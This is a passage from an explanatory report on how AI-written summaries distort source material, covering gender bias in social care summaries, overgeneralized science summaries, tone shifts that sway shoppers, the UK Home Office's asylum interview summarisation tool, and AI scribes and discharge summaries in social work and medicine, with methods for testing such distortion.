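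Councils allocate care one person at a time, so a single summary can matter even if these averages look small. BART ended one woman's summary with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which was missing from the man's version. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few uses for the difference to be statistically significant. The working paper points out that even one such sentence could influence a care professional.

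The study did not measure whether the summaries changed anyone's decisions. Rickman expects summaries to matter most when the reader does not know the case, such as when a manager is deciding how quickly to assign it to a worker. Meeting the person later should correct some wrong impressions, but probably not all.

It is also unclear whether the results apply to the tools that councils use now. Rickman tested small versions of Gemma and Llama 3 that could run on a consumer graphics card. Google replied that Gemma is now in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*. LSE says more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is not clear which models. Llama 3's good result may not hold for other documents, since Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarized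 Wikipedia content.

The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 may be the most important finding for risk tiers. The two models were released in the same year and did the same task with the same files, but only Gemma treated men and women differently. Its summaries could still count as "neutral" under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because the list of disqualifying functions does not include omission.

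### Research findings that become too broad

Summaries of research often make a result sound as if it applies to more people or situations than the researchers studied. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, of which 4,300 were summaries of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee called a conclusion "generalized" if it had at least one of the features in the table.

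| Feature | Original finding | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A claim about a whole category, without a number or a word such as "many" | Weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe option for young people with type 2 diabetes |
| Present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not cause significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine | Caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats |
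| A recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet for people who already have heart disease | Patients with heart disease should consider the Mediterranean diet as a preferred option |

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, the share rose to 89 percent with Llama 3.3, 65 percent with ChatGPT-4o and 46 percent with DeepSeek. Claude 2 stayed closest to the originals, at 19 percent.

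Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because none of the three Claude models they tested differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they generalized. The case is weaker for the newest of the three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generalized in 40 percent of its summaries, compared with 41 percent for ChatGPT-4.5. Both rates were about twice that of the abstracts, but ChatGPT-4.5's difference narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's narrowly missed it.

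The researchers also had a human baseline, which the audits of AI news answers lacked. For 100 medical articles, they compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for experts. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. Odds are the share with a feature divided by the share without it, so such conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common. If 30 percent of the expert summaries had generalized, about 68 percent of the AI summaries would have. Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse than these experts.

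When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request. On the medical abstracts, the share of summaries with generalized conclusions rose from 65 to 80 percent for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 percent for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one.

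Lowering the "temperature" setting, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token, did help. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76 percent lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Many office tools do not let users change this setting, so a buyer may need to ask the vendor about it.

Not every change the researchers counted would mislead someone. Many people use the present tense for a past finding, and the summary about coffee seems harmless. The one about dulaglutide is more worrying, because a doctor might overlook how long the trial lasted and what it compared. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified or whether readers misunderstood them. Their figures measure how often the wording became broader, and the share of seriously misleading summaries is probably lower. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates should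 not be applied to current ones.

### Whether the wording changes what readers do

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) examines how often summaries change the tone of a text and whether the change affects readers. The study used 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and on average the two labels differed in 26 percent of cases.

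The 26 percent figure includes many mild changes and probably some false ones. In a separate check, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched reviewers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If its errors on texts and on their summaries were independent, those errors alone would make about 15 percent of pairs appear to change. They are probably not independent, since hard-to-classify reviews often have hard-to-classify summaries, but the true rate could still be well below 26 percent.

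An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), includes a doubtful example. A customer praised a tablet's price and apps, complained about its storage and battery, and decided to return it. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral but labeled GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. A negative summary seems fair, since the customer was returning the tablet.

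For the experiment, the researchers deliberately chose summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. They recruited 70 people to read either these summaries or original reviews of products including headsets and radios. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the original reviews. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that people who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more.

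UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32 percent more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary. The difference is actually 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62 percent, and it applies only to summaries with the wrong tone. In the earlier version of the paper, a breakdown for four models shows that about 4 percent of the summaries turned neutral or negative Amazon reviews into positive ones. Shoppers who read ordinary AI summaries would therefore be affected much less on average.

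The experiment also lacked a group that read short, faithful summaries, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the false tone and how much from reading a tidy paragraph instead of a rambling review. A peer reviewer similarly objected that the study did not compare the models with human summarizers. The researchers replied that people could not write summaries on the scale at which companies use language models. That answer is reasonable for online shops, but less so for care files, which staff can and do summarize.

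A newer experiment, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of tone better. The researchers hand-edited Amazon's AI summaries of four products into a positive and a negative version of each. Both versions covered the same features. For example, a camera's autofocus was fast in one and slow in the other. The 278 participants rated each product three times: after reading its description, after reading either the AI summary or four customer reviews, and after reading the other.

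On average, participants' attitudes moved 0.64 points towards the summary on a five-point scale. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, especially when they came before the reviews. A negative summary shown first moved attitudes by an estimated 1.5 points, and a positive one by about 0.3. When the summaries came after the reviews, the estimated shifts were about 0.6 and 0.2 points. Participants generally rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

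When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants moved further towards the reviews. This suggests that reading the source can correct a misleading summary, even if the summary comes first. But the survey showed participants only four short reviews, whereas a caseworker with a 300-page file would have to decide to open it.

Wang and colleagues edited summaries from spring 2025, so their experiment shows how people react to tone but doesn't measure how often 2026 models get the tone wrong. Both experiments also asked about hypothetical purchases. A social worker has training and a duty to be fair, which might reduce the effect, but also has less time and more at stake than someone choosing a dog leash.

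### How to test for distortion

The most direct test for unequal treatment is to change one attribute of the person and compare the summaries. Rickman has published code, *samrickman/evaluate-llm-gender-bias-ltc* (2024), that does this for gender. An office could use the same method for age, nationality or religion.

1. Choose documents in which the attribute should make no difference to the summary.
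2. Make a copy of each document that changes only that attribute, and have someone compare the two versions.
3. Summarize each version several times with the tool's normal settings.
4. Hide names, pronouns and other clues, then have someone count the needed facts in each summary and note which ones it describes vaguely.
5. Check whether the two versions differ more from each other than repeated summaries of the same version do.

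The last step shows how much variation is due to chance. If the office also uses software to score the summaries, it should first run that software on the two versions of the source. Rickman had to drop a third program for scoring tone because it gave different scores to originals that differed only in gender. The swap test can't detect a tool that plays down everybody's needs equally.

A checker can find changes in certainty and scope by looking up the source passage behind each claim in the summary and marking the words that limit the claim. These include words for quantity ("two of the nine"), frequency ("sometimes") and certainty ("expects"), and words that identify who made the claim and when. The checker then records whether the summary kept or dropped each limit, and whether it added any. Counting these words in both texts does not work, because a summary is shorter and will nearly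 always have fewer.

Recording changes in both directions can show whether a model makes one kind more often. Given a plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 of 80 cautious medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3 of the 20 others. Careless rewording would probably have produced a more even split, so the result suggests that the model tends to broaden conclusions. The office can warn its readers about this tendency or try to correct it with different instructions.

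Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing distortion and found that fixing one problem often made another worse, so any correction needs its own test. When they made Llama 3 less likely to choose negative words, the share of review summaries with a changed tone fell from 14.5 to 13.6 percent, but the share that drew too heavily on the beginning of the review rose from 7 to 18 percent.

The most informative test is to give some people the source and others the summary, and ask both groups the same questions. For Harbour Road, the questions could be how urgently the home needs another visit and what the inspector should look at first. If the groups answer differently, the summary has changed something that matters, even if every claim in it is correct. A third group should read a summary written by a colleague, because shortening a document may change some answers no matter who does it.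 Nobody should read two versions of the same document, since the first would influence how they read the second.

This test takes the most staff time, and the number of readers it needs depends on how small a difference the office wants to detect. About 30 answers per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 52 versus 84 percent at the usual significance level. The same chance of detecting a gap of 50 versus 60 percent would require nearly 400 per group. Few offices can spare that many caseworkers, but each caseworker can answer questions about several files, and even a small test would probably reveal a distortion as large as the one in the shopping experiment.

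## Summaries in asylum and social care cases

In 2024 the UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, gave some caseworkers AI summaries of asylum interviews and compared their work with that of caseworkers who had none. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) concluded that the summaries saved time and did not change the quality of decisions. The evaluation deserves a close reading because a wrongly refused applicant may have to return to a country where they face torture or death.

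The tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker uses the summary to learn or recall the details of the case before writing the decision.

### What the pilots measured

The Home Office ran two eight-week pilots in the same two offices, the first in May and June 2024 and the second in September and October. In the first, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had it and 15 did not.

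| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes less with a summary, a saving of 32% | Caseworkers' own logs of 334 cases with the tool and 95 without |
| 9% of summaries were inaccurate or had missing information | Specialists' review of every summary before use |
| 77% of users said the summary helped them understand the case quickly | 26 survey responses |
| 65% would continue to use the tool | 26 survey responses |
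| 42% said the summary gave the right amount of information | 26 survey responses |
| 23% were not fully confident in the summary | 26 survey responses |
| Reviewers upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups | A dip-sample (a small selection of finished cases) of unpublished size |
| Nobody felt that the summary had influenced their decisions | 11 interviews |

The 23 percent who were not fully confident were six people. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), gives the figure as 23 percent of caseworkers, which makes it sound firmer than it is. The Home Office also surveyed users after the second pilot, but left those answers out because only six people replied.

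The 9 percent figure is much better evidence because specialists read every summary. But the Home Office did not publish how many of the rejected summaries contained false statements, how many left something out, or how serious the faults were.

The summaries also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search up to 50 pages for the passage behind it, and some of those interviewed said the tool saved them little time for this reason. The Home Office tested a second tool, Asylum Policy Search, which answers questions about conditions in applicants' home countries and gives references. Users said it provided enough information and references for 82 percent of their queries.

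A saving of 23 minutes, or 32 percent, implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that ministers also say caseworkers still read every document, and argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. That is probably true of someone new to the case, but a caseworker who already knows it might reread the transcript faster after reading the summary as a reminder.

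### Whether decisions stayed as good

The specialists removed the faulty summaries before any caseworker saw them, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. The pilots therefore tested the tool with people checking every summary, and can't show how the faulty 9 percent would have affected decisions if caseworkers had received them.

Even for the summaries that passed, the check on decisions was weak. If reviewers normally uphold 80 percent of decisions, checking all 429 logged cases would have given them an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of about 14 percentage points. They checked fewer cases than that, so only a larger drop would have shown up reliably. If the summaries had spoiled one decision in a hundred, these figures would not have revealed it.

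The Home Office adds that none of the reasons for rejecting a decision were related to the tool. But to trace a rejection to the tool, a reviewer would have to compare the summary with the transcript and see that the caseworker had repeated a mistake from the summary. The evaluation does not describe any such comparison.

The interviews are even weaker evidence about influence. People are not good at noticing what has swayed them. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, shoppers often underestimated how much a summary had changed their opinion of a product. Caseworkers also have a professional reason to believe they reach their own conclusions. The interviews are more useful on practical matters, such as the missing references, because users could describe what they had to do.

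The Home Office also compared outcomes between the two groups. It found no significant difference for the most common nationality, and acknowledged it had too few cases to test for differences among all groups of applicants. It chose the two offices because they were available, not because they were typical.

Most of these limits appear in the evaluation itself, which recommends fixing the tool's known problems before a full rollout and carrying out a larger study afterwards. In the key findings, the tools "did not appear" to affect decision quality, but in the conclusion, the summarizing tool "did not impact on decision quality". Both people and language models drop qualifications like this when they summarize.

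### From two offices to every caseworker

On 20 April 2026, the minister Alex Norris repeated the 9 percent figure in a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), and said the tool was not yet in operation. It became operational on 27 April. By then an MP had asked what the department was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers.

Norris replied on 28 April, in another answer published as the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026). He said that the tool cannot decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding one. Staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions, including whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. Specialists were still testing the policy search tool's output, and caseworkers could report errors to a dedicated inbox. The department was setting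 up the same arrangements for summaries.

None of this involves checking a summary before a caseworker reads it. Specialists checked 203 summaries in the following months, from April to July, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by the immigration law information service EIN. The Home Office therefore almost certainly no longer screens every summary, and caseworkers are very likely reading summaries of the kind that specialists removed from the pilots.

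Of those 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 (22 percent) failed. The other 19 were presumably flagged as doubtful. Specialists then gave 56 of the failed or flagged summaries a second review, and 30 (15 percent of the original sample) failed it. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about 5 points, so even the lower failure rate is probably higher than the pilots' 9 percent, though perhaps not by much.

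The two rates don't measure quite the same thing. According to a Home Office reply from September 2026, quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency with the facts. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. In the pilots, missing information was one of the two reasons for removing a summary. A specialist might still call a summary useless because of a glaring omission, but a summary that reads well and lacks a single vital fact could pass.

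*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group, compiles many of these figures and criticizes the Home Office for checking only 0.3 percent of summaries. The percentage is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool has written. The group assumed about 70,000, based on the average number of cases the department handles in four months, but the real number could be much smaller.

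A random sample of 203 summaries estimates the failure rate about as well for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, so the percentage sampled hardly matters. But sampling doesn't help applicants whose summaries are outside the sample. At a 15 percent failure rate, the department's own specialists would consider 1,500 of every 10,000 summaries unfit for use.

Caseworkers are supposed to catch the remaining errors, but Illingworth says the inbox received seven reports in four months. Some caseworkers probably noticed errors without reporting them, but seven is still too few for the Home Office to treat a lack of reports as a sign that the summaries are accurate.

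It is also hard to tell whether the rollout has made the system faster. According to Open Rights Group's analysis, the Home Office made about 42 percent fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision rose by 29 percent. This doesn't show that the tool slowed the system down. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) notes that the number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June, so there may have been fewer cases to decide. A saving of 23 minutes would also be too small to detect in a wait of weeks or months.

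These results may soon be out of date. Open Rights Group says the tool runs on GPT-4o, while WIRED describes the model as GPT-4 and reports that OpenAI will retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If the Home Office has to change models, its specialists will need to take a new sample.

### The legal opinion and the government's reply

In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, the barristers Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson concluded that parts of the Home Office's use of AI in asylum cases are likely to be unlawful. The group published the opinion in March 2026, before the rollout.

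The barristers' argument about fairness is probably their most important one for summaries. They think applicants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their case and how, and to see the summary. They think this right is strongest for interview summaries, because applicants know what they said and are well placed to correct mistakes.

EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* explains that caseworkers must by law consider all the relevant evidence, and that a caseworker who relies on a summary may miss some of it or base the decision on a factual error. According to the barristers, the Home Office could also breach its duty to make reasonable inquiries before it acts if it doesn't properly assess how accurate the tools are, whether they discriminate, and whether something other than AI could save as much time. They add that interview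 summaries contain sensitive personal data, such as a person's religion or sexual orientation, so legal requirements on accuracy and access apply.

This is advice to a group that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and a court might disagree. The barristers also had too little information to tell whether the pilots' faulty summaries contained hallucinations or other errors, or what standard of accuracy the specialists had applied.

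The government's main reply to its critics is that the tools don't make decisions. A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED in October 2026 that trained caseworkers do, and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation". The spokesperson also said the department regularly monitors the tools' performance and has promised to publish new evaluations. On discrimination, the Home Office has completed equality assessments for both tools, according to the 2025 evaluation, but has not published them.

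If caseworkers do read the whole transcript, the reply largely answers the argument about missed evidence. Alsherif and Deen point out that caseworkers do not have to check the AI output against the original, which is compatible with Norris's statement that they must read all the evidence. Someone can read a summary and then the transcript without comparing them, and may read the transcript with the summary's version already in mind.

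The reply doesn't address the argument about fairness, because applicants have an interest in correcting false statements whoever makes the final decision. They can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary of it, and Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that they "are not specifically told" about the use of AI in considering their claims.

Showing applicants the summary would be an easy way to find errors and omissions. It would cause some delay, since applicants might need a translation and their lawyers might dispute wording that doesn't affect the decision. That gives a Home Office trying to reduce a backlog some reason to resist, but applicants may already correct the 50-page record, and a one-page summary would add little to check.

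The Information Commission, which enforces data protection law, is investigating the department's refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and were trained on them. A campaigner at the group says the inspector of borders and immigration has also asked it for more information while choosing next year's inspections.

### Would a faulty summary still count as neutral?

The UK is outside the EU, so the AI Act does not apply to the Home Office. But the tool closely resembles an example in the European Commission's draft guidelines, which would exempt "neutral" summaries of asylum interviews from the high-risk rules. According to the Home Office, the tool only summarizes what the applicant said and does not recommend a decision.

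Suppose an applicant tells the interviewer:

> Two men came to my house after the meeting and said they would kill me. I went to the police, and they sent me away.

One summary reads, "Two men threatened to kill the applicant at her home after a meeting." It leaves out the police, although state protection is one of the legal criteria for refugee status. Another summary has the same sentence but adds, "She went to the police, who opened an investigation." The model invented the investigation, which makes it look as if the police were protecting her.

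Both summaries sound neutral because neither comments on the applicant's credibility or suggests an outcome. Neither fault would likely end the tool's exemption, because the draft's list of disqualifying functions does not include omission and probably does not cover accidental invention.

The Home Office's marking form has a similar gap, because a low score for consistency could make a summary fail but a low score for relevance could not. The invented investigation should get a low score for consistency, and the missing police visit should get a low score for relevance.

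The applicant would recognize either fault immediately, but she never sees the summary. The caseworker would have to read the transcript closely to notice, and someone checking the finished decision would also have to go back to the transcript.

An invented fact is more likely to be discovered later than an omitted one. If the refusal letter mentioned an invented police investigation, the applicant could dispute it on appeal. In July 2026, for example, a judge accused the Home Office of relying on an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a claim by a Moroccan woman and her child. WIRED did not say whether either asylum tool was involved. If a summary omits a fact, the letter may never mention it, and the applicant might reasonably assume that the caseworker had considered it and found it unconvincing.

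### AI notes in social work

The transcript of an asylum interview stays on file, so someone can check the summary against it, but in social work the text that AI writes can become the official record. Many social workers now record visits and meetings with AI tools that transcribe the speech and can draft a summary or case note from it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organization that researches AI and data, published a study of these tools, "Scribe and prejudice?", in February 2026.

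The institute carried out 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organization, says the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025. The Christian charity CARE (2026) cites the institute's finding that 85 local authorities use such tools.

Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all of the social workers interviewed described meaningful benefits from the tools. According to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools*, they mentioned less time spent on paperwork, better relationships with the people they support, and a better balance between work and home. These are substantial benefits in a job with heavy workloads. A social worker who isn't typing can pay more attention to the person in the room. Notes that a tired social worker writes from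 memory in the evening will also contain errors.

The most alarming errors were false warnings of suicidal thoughts, some of which CARE says got into official records. Such a warning could lead to an unnecessary intervention or affect how later readers of the file see the person. Social workers sometimes ask about suicide as a precaution, and a model could record it as a concern even if the person said no.

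Some social workers seem to check for such errors more carefully than others. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools, but their views of the tools' accuracy and of what human oversight involves "vary significantly". Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, also reports that views vary widely on who is responsible for oversight. A social worker who thinks the tool is nearly always right will presumably check less, so two colleagues using the same software could leave very different numbers of errors in their records.

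The councils' own evaluations provide little evidence of how accurate the tools are. The institute found that they focused on efficiency rather than on the people receiving care. It described current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. The Home Office, by contrast, had specialists read every summary in its pilots.

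Interviews are a good way to find out what kinds of errors occur and how people deal with them. One credible account is enough to show that a tool can put a false suicide warning on someone's file, and councils that haven't considered this possibility should start checking for it. But interviews can't show how often it happens. Suppose the 39 people had each used the tool for 100 notes, and one of them remembered a false warning. The true rate could be one in 3,900, or many times higher if others had approved false warnings without noticing. Interviews also wouldn't reveal differences like those Rickman found between summaries for men and women, because no social worker sees the same notes written about both a man and a woman.

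The same caution applies to the benefits. The institute spoke to social workers who had experience with the tools, a group that may underrepresent people who tried one and gave it up. It also spoke to only about two people per council, which is too few to compare councils or products. "Almost all" is good evidence that many users value the tools, but it doesn't measure how much time they save across the profession.

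A council could estimate the error rate by comparing a few hundred notes with the recordings they came from, including enough from visits where suicide or abuse came up. It would have to do this before deleting the recordings, and would need permission to keep some of them a little longer.

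## Summaries in medical records

Doctors use AI to write two main kinds of summary. An AI scribe, similar to the tools social workers use, records and transcribes a consultation and drafts a note. Other software condenses documents already in the record. It might draft a discharge summary, which tells a patient's general practitioner (GP) what happened in hospital, or shorten a hospital's letter for the GP's files.

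In both cases the summary usually becomes part of the medical record, where later readers treat it as a source. If a scribe notes a penicillin allergy that the patient does not have, a doctor at another hospital may avoid penicillin years later because of that note. If AI then summarizes the record, even a faithful summary will repeat the error. Clinicians also copy old passages into new notes without editing them. According to *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, this habit degrades the quality of notes.

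### False diagnoses in London

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy Londoner in his mid-20s who was invited to diabetic eye screening although he had never had diabetes. His GP practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that summarizes incoming documents. One of its summaries listed type 2 diabetes, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", doses of drugs he did not take, and a hospital address of 456 Care Road, Health City. It did not mention tonsillitis, which was why he had gone to hospital around that time.

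As a safeguard, a person at the practice reviewed every AI summary before filing it. An NHS representative told Nolan that the reviewer noticed the mistake and started correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. A screen showing which version was about to go into the record might have prevented this.

The representative called this a one-off human error, but any reviewer will occasionally miss a bad summary, and reviewers will miss more of them if the tool produces more. If a practice files 10,000 documents a year, 1 percent of the summaries are seriously wrong, and reviewers miss 2 percent of those, two patients a year will get a seriously wrong entry.

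The error was discovered because the man had a blood test booked for the next day, and the nurse asked him about the diagnosis. A patient who really had heart disease, or who was too confused to answer, might not have been able to correct it.

Other patients have found errors in their own records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient who was told of demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", but the scribe had left out "null". The case comes from Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, whose *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 patients' stories, several about errors that a health professional had missed.

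Medical records contained many errors before AI. *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*, in Pharmacy Business, reports another Healthwatch survey, in which a quarter of adults had noticed at least one error in their records. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes make more errors than clinicians do. Patients' stories can't answer that question, but several studies have counted errors in notes by both.

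### Errors in consultation notes

Elham Asgari, Dominic Pimenta and five colleagues had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations. Two doctors from a group of fifty checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of the note, and whether anything clinically relevant in the transcript was missing from the note. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

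| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 191 of 12,999 sentences in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, although the researchers emphasize that a given hallucination was more likely than a given omission to be major. The two percentages in the first row also have different denominators. The omission rate of 3.45 percent is a share of all the sentences in the transcripts. Much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in a note, so the share of relevant sentences omitted was higher.

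These averages cover 18 experiments, most of which changed the instructions to the model or the steps in writing the note, and the results varied widely. With one set of instructions, 25 notes contained 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions. When the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Listing the facts first sounds sensible, and a buyer comparing two products would have no way of knowing that one of them included this step.

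Pimenta and colleagues conclude that their best versions made fewer errors than people do, citing earlier research that found about 1 error and 4 omissions per clinician-written note. But they compare only their major errors with those figures, which seem to include minor ones. When minor omissions are counted too, their two best versions left out 3.4 and 2.2 things per note, which is still fewer than 4 but by a much smaller margin. Clinicians they asked to write notes from the transcripts hallucinated slightly more than the model and omitted less.

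All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells a product of this kind, and they tested a GPT-4 model from 2023. They gave the model finished transcripts of acted consultations, so the results don't include speech recognition errors. The doctors earned £5 for each note they checked, comparing about 29 sentences with a transcript of about 110, so they may have missed some errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives figures for studies of medical summaries that range from this study's 1.47 percent to 61.6 percent. Much of that spread must come from differences in models, documents and definitions.

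A Canadian audit tested complete products, including their speech recognition. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors to buy. According to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026), the tests used two simulated consultations. All 20 scribes had some problem. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Nine added made-up information, including referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned.

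The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, gives a figure of 45 percent for fabrication, which is the share of products that made something up at least once. If each product wrote two notes, between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes (23 to 45 percent) contained a fabrication.

This result and the 1.47 percent figure could describe scribes of similar quality, even though this one looks far worse, because the 1.47 percent figure counts sentences. At that rate, about 35 percent of 29-sentence notes would contain a hallucination if errors were independent. Two consultations are also too few to rank the products, and one unusual drug name could have caused errors in many of their notes.

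The audit also examined how Ontario had chosen the scribes. The province gave accuracy little weight in its scoring, relied heavily on vendors' claims about their own products, and did not require a live demonstration. Two acted consultations per product were enough to show that scribes recorded the wrong drugs.

An AI scribe can also repeat an interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them in the note and the other repeated 12. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words, the first scribe repeated 8 and the second repeated all 10. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the clinician's words, they repeated only 3 and 2, probably because the clinician's original English was also in the audio. A clinician who doesn't speak the patient's language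 is unlikely to catch errors in interpreting the patient's words, even by reading the note carefully.

Reports from daily use are less exact. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* describes an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British GPs, 141 of whom used a scribe. Of these, 55 percent rated its notes better than standard ones, while 32 percent saw errors often or always. Twenty (14 percent) reported errors with significant or critical implications. These answers are compatible because a note can be fuller and better organized than the one a GP would have typed and still contain a wrong dose.

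### Discharge summaries by doctors and by models

In three studies, doctors rated discharge summaries without being told which ones AI had written. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports a study at the University of California, San Francisco. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?* evaluates drafts by GPT-4o-mini. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* comes from a Dutch academic hospital.

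| | San Francisco | Imperial | Dutch hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 100 hospital stays, with both versions of each | 1,294 hospital stays, half with an AI summary and half with a clinician's | 292 pairs |
| Raters | 22 physicians | 12 doctors | 8 clinicians |
| Measure | Errors per summary | Share approved with only minor changes | Share that both reviewers trusted |
| AI | 2.91 | 92% | 85% |
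| Clinicians | 1.82 | 70% | 96% |
| Completeness | AI worse | AI better | AI worse |

In San Francisco, the AI summaries had 60 percent more errors than the physicians' summaries. The average error was equally serious in both, at about 1.3 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7. With more errors, a whole AI summary had a higher potential harm score than a physician's, 0.84 compared with 0.36, though both scores are low. One AI summary reached 4, the mark for potential permanent harm, and none of the physicians' summaries did.

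The same raters judged the two groups of summaries about equal in overall quality and had no clear preference. They found the AI summaries more concise and coherent, which may have made up for the extra errors. A hospital that asked its doctors only which summaries they preferred would have missed those errors.

The Imperial result points the other way, perhaps partly because the clinicians' summaries were weaker. Raters there would have approved only 70 percent of them with minor changes, while both Dutch reviewers trusted nearly all of the physicians' summaries. The figures aren't directly comparable because the reviewers answered different questions, but the same model will compare better with clinicians who write hurried summaries than with those who write careful ones.

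In the study of hospital course summaries (the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay), physicians revised texts from 100 admissions to meet a quality standard. They changed 31.5 percent of the AI text and 44.8 percent of the physician-written text. This supports the Imperial result, but the amount of editing doesn't measure how serious the faults were, since deleting a rambling paragraph changes more text than correcting a dose.

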